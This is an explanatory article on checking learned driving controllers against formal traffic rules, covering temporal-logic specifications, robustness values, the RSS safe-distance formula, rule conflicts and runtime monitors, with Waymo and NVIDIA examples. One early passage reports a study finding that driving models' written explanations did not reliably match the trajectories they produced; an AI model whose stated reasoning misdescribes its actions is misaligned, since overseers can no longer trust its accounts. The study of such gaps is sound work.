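# Checking and correcting learned driving controllers against formal rules

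## Learned driving controllers and the checks placed around them

A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, that outputs a planned trajectory or control commands for a vehicle or robot. Engineers train it on recorded and simulated driving instead of programming each manoeuvre by hand, so it can handle streets too varied to describe in advance. However, its code contains no explicit rule that makes the car stop at a stop line. To enforce such rules, developers can add a second program that checks the model's output against written rules while the vehicle is moving and intervenes when the output breaks one.

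Runtime verification is the general practice of checking a program one run at a time. Formal verification, an older approach, tries to prove before deployment that a program can never misbehave, but such proofs are mostly infeasible for large neural networks. Runtime verification is far easier but covers less, because it checks only the current plan and not others the model might produce later.

### What goes in and what comes out

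Alpamayo, a family of open driving models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is an example of a learned driving controller. The model takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026). *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the motion history as 16 poses from the past 1.6 seconds. The model first writes a brief explanation that links a driving decision to its causes. A second network then turns random noise, over several steps, into a series of acceleration and curvature values (curvature is how sharply the path bends). Software converts these into positions.

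The result is a planned trajectory, which gives the controller's target positions and speeds for the next few seconds. The following invented example has five waypoints, for a car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) that brakes steadily at 2 m/s².

| Time from now | Distance ahead of the front bumper's present position | Sideways offset | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 9 m | 0 m | 8 m/s |
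| 2 s | 16 m | 0 m | 6 m/s |
| 3 s | 21 m | 0 m | 4 m/s |
| 4 s | 24 m | 0 m | 2 m/s |
| 5 s | 25 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

Suppose a stop line lies 24 metres ahead. The plan is smooth and unhurried, but it puts the car one metre over the line. To catch this, a program needs a specification, which is a rule precise enough for the program to decide whether a trajectory satisfies it. Researchers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. A monitor is a program that checks the trajectory against the specification without changing anything. For this rule, it only has to compare the largest distance in the table with 24 metres.

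The check should be on the trajectory, which the car follows, even though the model's written explanation is in English and might seem easier to check. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's account of an early version, reports that further training made the explanations consistent with the driving. However, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), an independent test, took scenes in which a model's explanation committed it to moving left or right, and compared that direction with the side on which the trajectory from the same output ended. The stated direction did not reliably predict the trajectory, and the models differed sharply in how well the two matched.

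### Why a good average does not settle the matter

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has some of the strongest average safety figures in the field. It reports over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers, and 82% fewer causing any injury. Even if accurate, these figures don't show whether the cars follow a particular traffic rule, because most violations do not end in a crash.

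School buses are the clearest case. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, traces the fault to a feature meant to keep the car from impeding priority vehicles, including buses. A new software release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions, and it began treating the waiting car as being in the bus's way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, so the episode adds nothing to crash statistics. The regulator has since opened a query into whether the software fix worked, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after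 Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports similar incidents on freeways, eight with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November, again without a collision.

Ordinary mileage is weak statistical evidence that a controller handles rare scenes. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset, collects 4,021 driving segments of kinds that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. A controller that failed in every such scene would still do well in more than 99.97% of an ordinary sample. To be 95% confident that the controller fails in fewer than 1% of rare scenes, an evaluator needs about 300 independent rare scenes without a failure, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. At a rate of 0.03%, the evaluator would need about a million ordinary scenes to find 300 rare ones. Those 300 would be a mix of rare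 kinds, so only some would involve stopped school buses.

A monitor avoids the counting problem because it checks each plan against the rule, however rare the scene, but it can still be misled by bad inputs. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote human assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past with the stop arms still out, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal accident investigators. Even a monitor with a flawless school-bus rule would have approved that plan if it had relied on the same answer.

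### Where a check can sit

A controller may produce several candidate plans before choosing one. Alpamayo generates trajectories from random noise, so repeating that stage with new noise can give a different trajectory for the same scene. A check at this point can reject the candidates that break a rule, and the controller then chooses among the rest. Generating extra candidates takes computing time, and if they all break the rule, none are left to choose from.

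A check placed after the trajectory is chosen has only that trajectory to examine, but it still covers several seconds ahead. In the stop-line example, it detects the overrun immediately, while the car is still far enough away that braking at 2.08 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² would stop it at the line.

The final steering and braking command is the last thing software can intercept, and a check there can also catch errors introduced after planning. But a single command contains no information about the next five seconds, so the rule has to become a condition on the present moment, such as that the car could still stop before the line if it braked as hard as its limits permit. With a limit of 6 m/s², the example car meets that condition for nearly 3.8 seconds. By then it has half a metre left and must brake three times as hard as planned, so moving the check to the final command turns an imperceptible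 correction into a jolt.

Conditions of this kind can come with a proof. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) explains ModelPlex, a technique that starts with a control envelope, a mathematical description of the control choices that engineers have proved safe. ModelPlex uses the envelope to derive a test on the values before and after each control decision. The test can treat the controller as a black box, so it works the same way whether or not the controller contains a neural network.

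Developers can also apply checks during training, before the car reaches a road. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, a component called a shield can limit which actions the model tries. This influences what the model learns, but nothing checks the finished model's actions unless the shield stays in place after training.

### Responses, and how much they disturb

A system that finds a violation can warn, raising an alert but leaving the plan unchanged. It can also block the plan, replace it with a fallback (a separate, simpler plan such as braking to a stop in the lane), or repair it by changing only the part that breaks the rule. Blocking alone leaves a moving car without instructions, so in practice a block needs a replacement ready.

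*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) adds a monitor that predicts violations during the drive and raises an alert, but leaves the steering to the controller. The paper applies it to two neural lane-keeping controllers that had to follow a long 180-degree left turn in CARLA, a driving simulator. Earlier work had found that some trajectories violated the specification, which limited the car's distance from its intended path, among other things.

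The checking layer consists of the monitor and whatever blocks, replaces or corrects the controller's output. The base controller is the controller without this layer, and an intervention is any occasion on which the layer changes or blocks its output. Intrusiveness is how often, how much and with what effect the checking layer changes what the base controller would have done. A count of interventions covers only the first of these, so it can't distinguish a slight correction from a severe one. In the stop-line example, a single intervention that brakes at 2.08 m/s² moves the stopping point back by one metre, which a passenger would not notice. One that brakes at 6 m/s² from the start also satisfies the rule, but it stops the car after about 8 metres, about 16 metres short of the line, with traffic behind it.

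The central difficulty of the field is enforcing the rules while preserving the model's driving. A layer that holds the car at a standstill by rejecting every plan is useless, even though the car never runs a stop line or exceeds a speed limit. A layer that never intervenes leaves the model's driving unchanged, including its violations. Any claim that a layer achieves full compliance therefore also needs a figure for how much of the original driving it preserved.

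Stopping can also cause problems. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres in Waymo and Zoox cars injured test drivers, some of whom needed months off work. Nothing links those injuries to a checking layer, but a fallback that brakes hard would put the same forces on the people inside. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, mentions robotaxis that stopped at intersections during a power cut. Waymo's interim response to the closed-lane incidents, as Rivers describes it, was to take the cars off freeways altogether. Like the all-blocking layer, but at the scale of a fleet, this prevents such incidents by removing the freeway service.

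### What Waymo and NVIDIA describe

Both companies put checks around their learned models, though they say little about how these work. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a separate onboard validation layer that verifies the trajectories from the car's generative model. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, dates Waymo's piece to 9 December 2025. The company's underlying model produces explicit objects and road elements alongside its internal representations, and Waymo gives validation as one reason for having them. This makes sense, since a rule about stop lines needs a stop line to refer to. The validation layer may not be fully independent, however, because the component that generates trajectories also generates signals for validating them. A mistake in that component could conceivably affect both the plan and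 its check.

Waymo's newer *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) goes further, calling the layer "AI-based" and saying that it monitors every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. If a path violates a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop", but Waymo does not specify whether that means blocking, replacing or repairing the path. Waymo also publishes neither the rules nor a proof that every accepted trajectory satisfies them, and learned parts inside the checker would make such a proof harder to give.

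NVIDIA's design is on the road in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes an end-to-end model, which turns sensor data into driving decisions, paired with a parallel classical safety stack that duplicates sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA says the model does the core driving and the classical stack adds redundancy and guardrails. The CLA's system is level 2 driver assistance, so a human is responsible for supervising it, whereas a Waymo robotaxi has no human driver. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows two possible plans, labelled "Validated E2E Plan" and "Fallback Plan", which suggests that the classical stack supplies a replacement when the model's plan fails validation.

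Neither company appears to have published how often these layers step in. There is no figure in the December post, the CLA page, Waymo's August post or NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, which pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks". Without one, an outsider cannot tell how much of Waymo's crash record to credit to the model and how much to the layer. Even a published rate would be ambiguous, because few interventions could mean either that the model drives well or that the monitor misses problems.

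### Evidence from controllers that were not learned

Measured results therefore have to come from research, and much of that research did not use learned controllers. For example, *A Control Architecture for Provably-Correct Autonomous Driving* (Aasi, Vasile and Belta, 2021) used model predictive control, which picks commands by solving an optimisation problem over the next stretch of driving. It included the traffic rules as constraints in that problem, and added runtime monitoring to compensate for differences between the optimiser's simple vehicle model and a more detailed one. The architecture was tested in CARLA.

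Methods like this can carry over to a neural network because the check needs only the plan and the state of the car and its surroundings, whatever produced the plan. However, an intervention rate or average correction measured on an optimiser is a poor forecast for a network that learned from human driving. An optimiser that already has the rules among its constraints should break them mainly when its model of the car is slightly off, and a small correction will often be enough. The network can break a rule because it misread the scene or because the drivers it learned from also broke the rule, so its violations may be more frequent and much larger.

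## Writing traffic rules as formal specifications

The stop-line check in the example above was a single comparison with 24 metres, but a real stop-line rule requires the car to halt in the right place before it drives on. A program can test this only after someone has defined "halt" and "the right place".

### From a German stop sign to a formula

The German road traffic regulations (StVO), which the Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes online, require a driver at a stop sign to stop and give way. A separate entry on stop lines adds that the driver must stop at the line and, if necessary, again where the road ahead comes into view. Neither entry gives a figure for how long the car must stay stopped, how slow counts as stopped, or how close to the line it must be.

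Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned these entries into a formula in four steps. They collected the legal sources, including court decisions and commentaries. They then wrote a more exact rule in ordinary language: before entering the intersection, the car must stop in front of the line for at least a set time. Next they split that sentence into predicates, which are statements that are true or false at each moment. Finally they joined the predicates with temporal operators. With the names spelled out, the result is:

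```
always (
    (passing the stop line  and  at a stop sign  and  no working traffic light)
    implies
    once ( for the next 3 s: stop line just ahead  and  standing still )
)
```

In other words, before the car passes a stop line at a stop sign, it must stand still for three continuous seconds with the line just ahead. The specification includes a condition about traffic lights because a different rule applies where lights are working.

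Several words had to become numbers or tests on the way.

| Wording | Test in the program |
|---|---|
| Standing still | Speed within 0.1 m/s of zero |
| Just ahead | Line in front of the car and less than 1.0 m away |
| For a set time | 3.0 s |
| Passing the line | Line just ahead at one time step and not at the next |

Maierhofer and colleagues chose these numbers themselves and list them as "user-defined parameters". Although lawyers at the University of Würzburg advised them, the researchers cite no statute or judgment for the three seconds. A driver who stops 1.4 metres short of the line, waits five seconds and then drives on violates the formula, even though this would hardly count as breaking the law.

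The formula also omits a second stop at the point where the road comes into view, because the paper assumes that the car can see the whole intersection. If there is no painted line, the regulations require drivers to stop where they can see the other road. The formula applies only to a car that passes a line, so any behaviour satisfies it in that case. A separate formula covers the duty to give way.

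### Operators and robustness values

The stop-line formula is in metric temporal logic (MTL), whose operators can include time limits. The simpler linear temporal logic (LTL) normally deals only with the order of events. The survey *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) gives an LTL example in which a car must slow down until a pedestrian on the road reaches the pavement. A rule that the car must stop within five seconds needs MTL.

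Signal temporal logic (STL) works with time limits and measured quantities such as speed and distance. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, point out that an MTL traffic rule can be rewritten in STL by replacing each true-or-false statement with a quantity that must be greater than zero. For example, "standing still" becomes 0.1 m/s minus the car's speed.

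This change makes it possible to calculate a robustness value, which measures by how much a trajectory satisfies a rule (if positive) or violates it (if negative). This value is unrelated to the robustness of a neural network. A formula's value is calculated from the values of its parts.

| Formula | Holds when | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| not A | A fails | A's value with the sign reversed |
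| A and B | Both hold | The smaller of the two |
| A or B | At least one holds | The larger of the two |
| always A | A holds at every step | A's lowest value over those steps |
| eventually A | A holds at some step from now on | A's highest value over those steps |
| once A | A held at some step up to now | A's highest value over those steps |
| A until B | B comes true at some step, and A holds up to then | For each step at which B might come true, the lower of B's value there and A's lowest value up to there; then the highest of these results |

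"A implies B" needs no row of its own, since it means "not A, or B".

If the speed limit is 90 km/h and a plan has speeds of 78, 82, 85, 84 and 80 km/h, the margins below the limit are 12, 8, 5, 6 and 10. The rule must hold at every step, so its value is the smallest margin, 5. The value depends only on the worst step, so it doesn't measure how long a violation lasts. If the top speed were 93 instead of 85, the value would be −3 whether the car held that speed for one step or for the whole plan.

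The stop-line rule's value also depends on the units chosen, because calculating it involves comparing a distance with a speed. Suppose a car creeps over the line at a constant 0.3 m/s. In its last three seconds before the line it covers 0.9 metres, so it stays within the one-metre limit by at least 0.1 metres, but its speed is 0.2 m/s too high to count as standing still. The smaller of 0.1 and −0.2 is −0.2, and no other three-second stretch gives a higher value, so the rule's value at the crossing is −0.2. With speed in km/h, the same driving would give −0.72. Developers therefore have to scale the quantities before the values mean much. Lin and colleagues present avoiding "excessive manual tuning" as an advantage of their own way of computing robustness.

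A car can also satisfy the same rule by at most 0.1, which is what a perfectly stationary car scores on standing still. A higher value under one rule than under another therefore does not show that the car obeyed the first rule more carefully.

### Rules that link a scene to a command

Some systems use simpler rules, which require the command to lie in a given range if a condition holds in the present scene. *T4PC* (Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues) uses such rules to train driving networks, and *Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance* (Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses them to correct commands on the road. Both evaluate the condition on a scene graph, a structure that lists the objects in a scene and the relations between them, such as which lane a traffic light controls. One rule in *T4PC* requires a car in the rightmost lane, outside a junction, to keep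 its steering command below 0.07 so that it does not steer off to the right.

When a rule sets a permitted range for a command, a command outside that range can be corrected by replacing it with the nearest permitted value, which is easy to find. An STL formula with a value of −3 shows that the rule is violated and roughly how badly, but finding a trajectory that satisfies the formula takes further work.

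The simpler form, however, has no memory. T4PC covers stop signs with two rules drawn from Virginia's driving code. If the car is moving at 0.1 m/s or more and a stop sign within 10 metres applies to it, the acceleration command must be −1 or lower, which is full braking. If the car is slower than that and the 7 metres ahead are clear, the command must be at least 0.75. Neither rule can express "for three seconds", so the car must set off as soon as it stops. Taken literally, the rules would then make it brake again as soon as it reached 0.1 m/s, and this would repeat until the sign no longer applied. To prevent this, something outside the rules would have to record that the car had already stopped. Toledo and colleagues leave rules about time to future work.

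Standard STL cannot express "every other car at this intersection", so software has to copy the rule for each car, whereas a condition on a scene graph can refer to anything in the lane ahead. STL also needs a stretch of trajectory to evaluate, and a plan may end before the period the rule covers is over. A common convention for "always", which Lin and colleagues describe for a related calculation, is to count the missing steps as satisfied. A five-second plan can therefore pass a ten-second rule even though only the first five seconds were checked.

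### When rules conflict

In T4PC, another rule requires a car at a green light to accelerate if nothing is within 10 metres ahead of it. If the scene graph links both a green light and a stop sign to the car's lane, the green-light rule requires a command of at least 0.25 and the stop-sign rule requires −1 or lower, so no command satisfies both. The German formula avoids this clash with its condition about working traffic lights.

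Developers can look for such conflicts in advance. T4PC searches a dataset for scenes in which two rules apply together and checks that at least one output would satisfy both. If none would, the developer has to rewrite the rules. This check covers only scenes in the dataset, so if no recording contains a stop sign beside a green light, the conflict goes undetected until a car encounters such a scene. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes a search that could find conflicts that appear in no recording. It turns each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks attached, and combines the automata to find where the rules conflict.

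Rewriting the rules is not enough when both are correct but road conditions make it impossible to follow them both. Suppose a van has broken down in the car's lane, beside a solid line. The German regulations forbid drivers to cross such a line, even partly. They allow drivers to cross some lines at the edge of the road, for instance to reach a driveway with no other access, but the entry on solid lines contains no exception for a blocked lane.

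In this invented version, the van leaves 1.2 metres of the lane free and the car is 1.8 metres wide. The opposite lane is empty. The specification has three rules: keep one metre away from obstacles, do not cross the solid line, and do not hold up traffic.

| Plan | Missing clearance | Distance over the line | Time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0 m | 0 m | Until the van moves |
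| Pass close to the van | 0.5 m | 1.1 m | 0 s |
| Pass with full clearance | 0 m | 1.6 m | 0 s |

Every plan breaks at least one rule, so a rule hierarchy ranks the rules. It compares the plans on the most important rule first and uses a lower one only to break a tie. If clearance comes first, then the line, then traffic, the car waits, even for hours. If the line comes last, the car passes with full clearance and goes 1.6 metres over the line. If traffic comes first and clearance last, the car squeezes past the van to stay closer to its own lane. A real specification would put a rule against collisions above all three, which would prevent the car from passing while another car was coming.

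Rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019, rank rules more flexibly. Two rules can have equal rank or be left unranked relative to each other, so engineers don't have to decide whether, say, signalling matters more than keeping to the right. The drawback is that there may be no single best plan among several acceptable ones.

Least-violation planning instead gives each kind of violation a weight, adds up the weighted violations and picks the plan with the lowest total. Suppose each metre over the line adds 1 point, each metre of missing clearance adds 2, and each 100 seconds of waiting adds 1. Passing close scores 2.1 points and passing with full clearance scores 1.6, so the car should wait if it expects the van to move within 160 seconds and pass with full clearance otherwise. Doubling the penalty for waiting would reduce that limit to 80 seconds, and traffic law does not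 specify these weights.

Mehdipour and colleagues' survey gives an example ranking that puts clearance to pedestrians before staying in lane, and staying in lane before the speed limit. Few people would object to that order, but the survey also reports no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow prioritised rules of this kind. The van example suggests that this is because swapping two rules in the middle of a list changes whether the car breaks the law.

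Some apparent conflicts are exceptions that the law already provides for. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, distinguish exceptions, where the rule does not apply or another rule overrides it, from violations, where the driver breaks the rule. In their red-light example, the basic formula requires the car to stop before the line. The extended formula adds an "or" that also allows the car to cross the line when an emergency vehicle is behind it.

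If the rule includes the exception, a car that makes way for an ambulance commits no violation, and a monitor would not need to intervene. Ranking the rules instead could lead to the same driving, but the car would still have broken a rule, so the choice affects any count of violations. The exception doesn't address cross traffic or how far past the line the car may go, so other rules have to cover both.

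### How much law exists in this form

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have produced much of the German material. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, gives nine rules for motorways. Four general rules require keeping a safe distance, not braking without reason, obeying speed limits and not driving so slowly that traffic backs up. The other five cover stopping, driving faster than traffic on the left, reversing and U-turns, making room for emergency vehicles in a jam, and letting cars merge. The intersection paper gives five rules, on stop signs, traffic lights, giving way to the right, priority signs and left turns.

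*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) takes a similar approach with LTL, concentrating on roads with separate carriageways. *Efficiently Ensuring Traffic Rule Compliance of Motion Plans by Incorporating Scenario Knowledge* (Lercher, Reisenberg and Althoff, 2025) reports that researchers have put parts of both German and Chinese traffic law into temporal logic.

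The intersection rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams and signals from police officers, which account for much of the difficulty of city driving. They would not cover a German equivalent of the school-bus cases at all.

Extending the rules also makes them longer, because a general formula must distinguish every combination of turning directions and priorities. Lercher and colleagues remove the parts that cannot matter in the current scene. If no car is approaching from the right, for example, they drop the whole rule about giving way to the right. They prove that the shorter formula accepts the same trajectories in that scene, and in their experiments planning was 5.8 to 68 times faster.

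Researchers have checked the formulas in two main ways, with lawyers and with recorded traffic. Lawyers mostly review a rule at the second of the four steps, while it is still in ordinary language. A lawyer who knows no formal logic can judge whether "at least three seconds in front of the line" is a fair reading of the law. The later translation into predicates is harder for a lawyer to check, and it could contain an error even if the lawyer approved the rule.

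The motorway study tested its rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. The intersection study used drone recordings of two German intersections, along with simulated and hand-made scenes. Nearly all the recorded drivers obeyed the priority and left-turn rules, and about 90% obeyed the stop-line rule. Most of those who broke it rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line.

The 90% figure overstates compliance among drivers who faced the stop sign, because most of the recorded vehicles never passed it and so satisfied the rule automatically. If, for illustration, a quarter of the vehicles had passed the sign, the 10% that violated the rule would be 40% of that group. The recordings also can't show whether many drivers break the law at stop signs or the formula is stricter than the law. They can show that the formulas run on real trajectories and do not produce absurd results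 in ordinary driving.

### Vague law and exact formulas

A more basic objection is that traffic law is deliberately vague. It uses words such as "necessary" and "endanger" and relies on police officers and judges to apply them with common sense. Esterle and colleagues themselves call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined".

Maierhofer and colleagues reply in the motorway paper that the law is imprecise because courts have to decide cases without much evidence. After a crash, nobody may know the exact gap between two cars, but an automated vehicle records its surroundings, so it can work with exact limits. They add that obeying the rules strictly need not disrupt traffic, because automated vehicles react faster than people.

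This works well where the vagueness comes from missing measurements, as with following distance, but less well where the law leaves room for judgement. In the intersection formulas, endangering another car partly means being up to 15 metres ahead of it in the shared part of the junction while it brakes at 1 m/s² or more. That is gentle braking, half as hard as the stop in the earlier example. The test also doesn't depend on why the other driver is braking, so someone slowing down to look for a parking space would count as endangered.

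The motorway rule on needless braking lists the acceptable reasons for braking hard and treats all other hard braking as unnecessary. A car that brakes sharply for a deer standing on the verge, with nothing yet in its lane, would seem to break the rule, though few judges would agree.

Engineers can add the deer to the list, as Manas and Paschke added the ambulance, but they have to think of it in advance, which a human driver does not. A court can also settle unusual cases after a human driver has acted, whereas a checking layer applies its definition immediately in every car that has it. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their system, which enforces the stated rules even when that sacrifices something the developer left unstated.

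Still, leaving the rules informal does not avoid these decisions. A learned controller that rolls over a stop line at 0.3 m/s also has an implicit definition of stopping, learned from its training data, that nobody can look up. With a formal rule, anyone who thinks three seconds is too long can find the number in the formula and argue for two.

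## Checking a planned trajectory before it is driven

Checking a plan against the three-second stop rule can prevent a violation only if the check finishes before the car drives the plan. Driving models often produce a new plan every 100 milliseconds, so if a check takes much longer than that, the controller will have already replaced the plan by the time the result arrives.

### One monitoring cycle

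A plan contains only the car's own motion, so the monitor adds the map, with its lanes, stop lines and speed limits, and the predicted positions of other road users at each time step in the plan. It needs these predictions to check rules about following distance or giving way.

The monitor then determines which rules apply. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, gave each of six articles of Chinese traffic law a trigger, a condition on the scene and the car's recent motion that switches the check on. Their monitor took about 1.3 milliseconds in a real commercial vehicle. It checks what the car has already done, but a monitor for planned trajectories also needs to determine which rules apply. A wrong trigger makes the result wrong even if the rule itself is good, for example when the monitor applies a ban on left turns where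 there is none.

For each rule that applies, the monitor computes every quantity in the formula at every time step, combines the results into a robustness value and compares it with a threshold. A threshold of zero accepts even plans that barely satisfy the rule. A higher threshold allows for errors in measurement and prediction but also rejects some plans that comply.

The right setting depends on the monitor's purpose. Yu and colleagues designed their monitor for government enforcement, so they wanted few false alarms. Gressenbuch and Althoff, in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, trained networks to predict violations by other drivers so that an automated car could react in time. They scored the networks with a measure that gives finding violations twice the weight of avoiding false alarms.

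### How much distance is safe

A rule about following distance needs a number for "safe". Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived one as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of careful driving from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The distance is safe if the car behind would avoid a collision even in a specific bad case. In that case the leader suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows for, while the follower accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes, at a guaranteed minimum rate, until it stops. The smallest safe distance is:

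```
v_r·t  +  ½·a·t²  +  (v_r + a·t)² / (2·b_r)  −  v_f² / (2·b_f)
```

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b_r is the rear car's minimum braking and b_f is the front car's maximum braking. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

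Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 6 m/s², and the leader may brake at 8 m/s². The first three terms are 10, 0.25 and 36.75 metres, and subtracting the fourth, 25 metres, gives a safe distance of 22.0 metres. If engineers count on the follower braking at only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, the third term rises to 55.1 metres and the safe distance to 40.4 metres. The follower would then have to stay about two seconds behind instead of 1.1 seconds.

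Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe these parameters as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. If the car ahead brakes harder than the assumed maximum, the guarantee fails. Assuming unlimited braking would remove that risk, but it means treating every car ahead as stationary, and the safe distance in the example would be 47.0 metres. The group wants regulators to set the values, but researchers meanwhile choose their own. In *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems in CARLA*, Zapridou, Bartocci and Katsaros used the same formula to monitor a cruise-control system, with a response time of 0.05 seconds, a minimum braking of 2.9 m/s² and a maximum of 9.8 m/s². With their values, two cars at 20 m/s need 51.4 metres between them.

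The proof that the formula prevents rear-end collisions also depends on how the follower responds once the gap is too small. It may not exceed the acceleration limit during the response time, and after that it must brake at least at the minimum rate until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Because the gap was safe a moment earlier, this response is enough to avoid a collision. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later verified the distances formally for cars driving in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

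When another car cuts in closely, the gap is already too small at the first step of any plan. A monitor that required a safe gap at every step would therefore reject every plan, including one that brakes correctly. The version of the German motorway rule that Gressenbuch and Althoff use avoids this by suspending the requirement for three seconds after a car cuts in.

The next example applies the formula to a whole plan. A car 30 metres behind another plans to hold 20 m/s for five seconds. The car in front is also driving at 20 m/s but is predicted to slow down gently, at 1 m/s². The other parameters are the same as those that gave 22.0 metres.

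| Time from now | Predicted speed of leader | Gap | Safe distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 30.0 m | 22.0 m | 8.0 m |
| 1 s | 19 m/s | 29.5 m | 24.4 m | 5.1 m |
| 2 s | 18 m/s | 28.0 m | 26.8 m | 1.2 m |
| 3 s | 17 m/s | 25.5 m | 28.9 m | −3.4 m |
| 4 s | 16 m/s | 22.0 m | 31.0 m | −9.0 m |
| 5 s | 15 m/s | 17.5 m | 32.9 m | −15.4 m |

The rule must hold at every step, so its value is −15.4 and the monitor rejects the plan. The two cars do not touch in any row, but the plan fails because the follower would no longer be able to cope with hard braking. The monitor flags this more than two seconds before the gap becomes too small.

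### When the rule outlasts the plan

If the plan had ended after two seconds, it would have passed with 1.2 metres to spare, because missing steps are usually counted as satisfied. Counting them as violated can reject good plans. For example, a rule may forbid a car from crossing a stop line until it has stood still there for three seconds. A good five-second plan may bring the car to a halt only in its last second. The ordinary "until" operator rejects this plan because it requires the full three-second stop to be completed within the plan.

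*Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) includes "weak" operators for such cases. A weak "until" also holds if the car never completes its stop, as long as it does not cross the line. This accepts the good plan, but it also accepts one that ends five metres before the line with the car still moving at 10 m/s. Even braking at 6 m/s², that car would need more than eight metres to stop. The monitor can catch this second plan by checking whether the car could still stop before the line from the plan's final state, which is the condition described earlier for single commands. The safe-distance formula is a test of this type, since it reduces everything that might happen after a given moment to two speeds and a gap.

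A plan also doesn't include what the car has already done, so the monitor needs its own records to determine whether the car has completed its stop and may drive on. Ulus writes each rule as a condition on the recorded history and a requirement on the predicted future. For the stop line, the condition would be that the car has not yet completed its stop, and the requirement would be that it does not cross until it has. The monitor updates the condition as the car drives. When the condition holds, the monitor discards any candidate plan that fails the requirement.

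Some tools check rules about the future by waiting. The library that Zapridou and colleagues connected to CARLA rewrites a rule about the next few seconds as an equivalent rule about the last few, so it can give a result only after those seconds have passed. This works for testing, but on the road the result comes too late to prevent the violation.

*ProbGuard* (2025) uses probability to warn earlier. It handles rules of the form "whenever A happens, B must follow within K steps". A small program tracks whether B is still due, and a Markov chain, which is a table, gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. *ProbGuard* uses both to calculate the probability that the car will never violate the rule, and can raise an alarm when that probability falls too low. However, the car may still respond in time, and the table may be wrong.

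### One predicted future or every legal one

The verdict in the following-distance example depends on a single prediction about the leader. If the leader is predicted to brake but holds its speed, the margin stays at 8.0 metres and the monitor has rejected a good plan. If the leader is predicted to hold its speed but brakes, the monitor has accepted a bad plan.

How often this happens depends on the rule. Gressenbuch and Althoff compared two ways of predicting rule violations, using recordings of traffic on German motorways. The baseline predicted each vehicle's trajectory and then checked it against three rules. Its average position error grew from 0.01 metres at the first step to 0.76 metres after four seconds, enough to reverse the verdict on any plan with a smaller margin. The alternative used networks that take recent robustness values as inputs and predict violations without first predicting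 a trajectory. It did better than the baseline on safe distance and equally well on speed limits.

Neither method was much use for predicting needless braking. It occurred in only 0.02% of time steps, so there were few examples to learn from, and by definition it has no visible cause. The direct networks could not recognise it more than about two seconds ahead. This is a serious weakness, because a following car needs to be ready for the car ahead to brake for no apparent reason.

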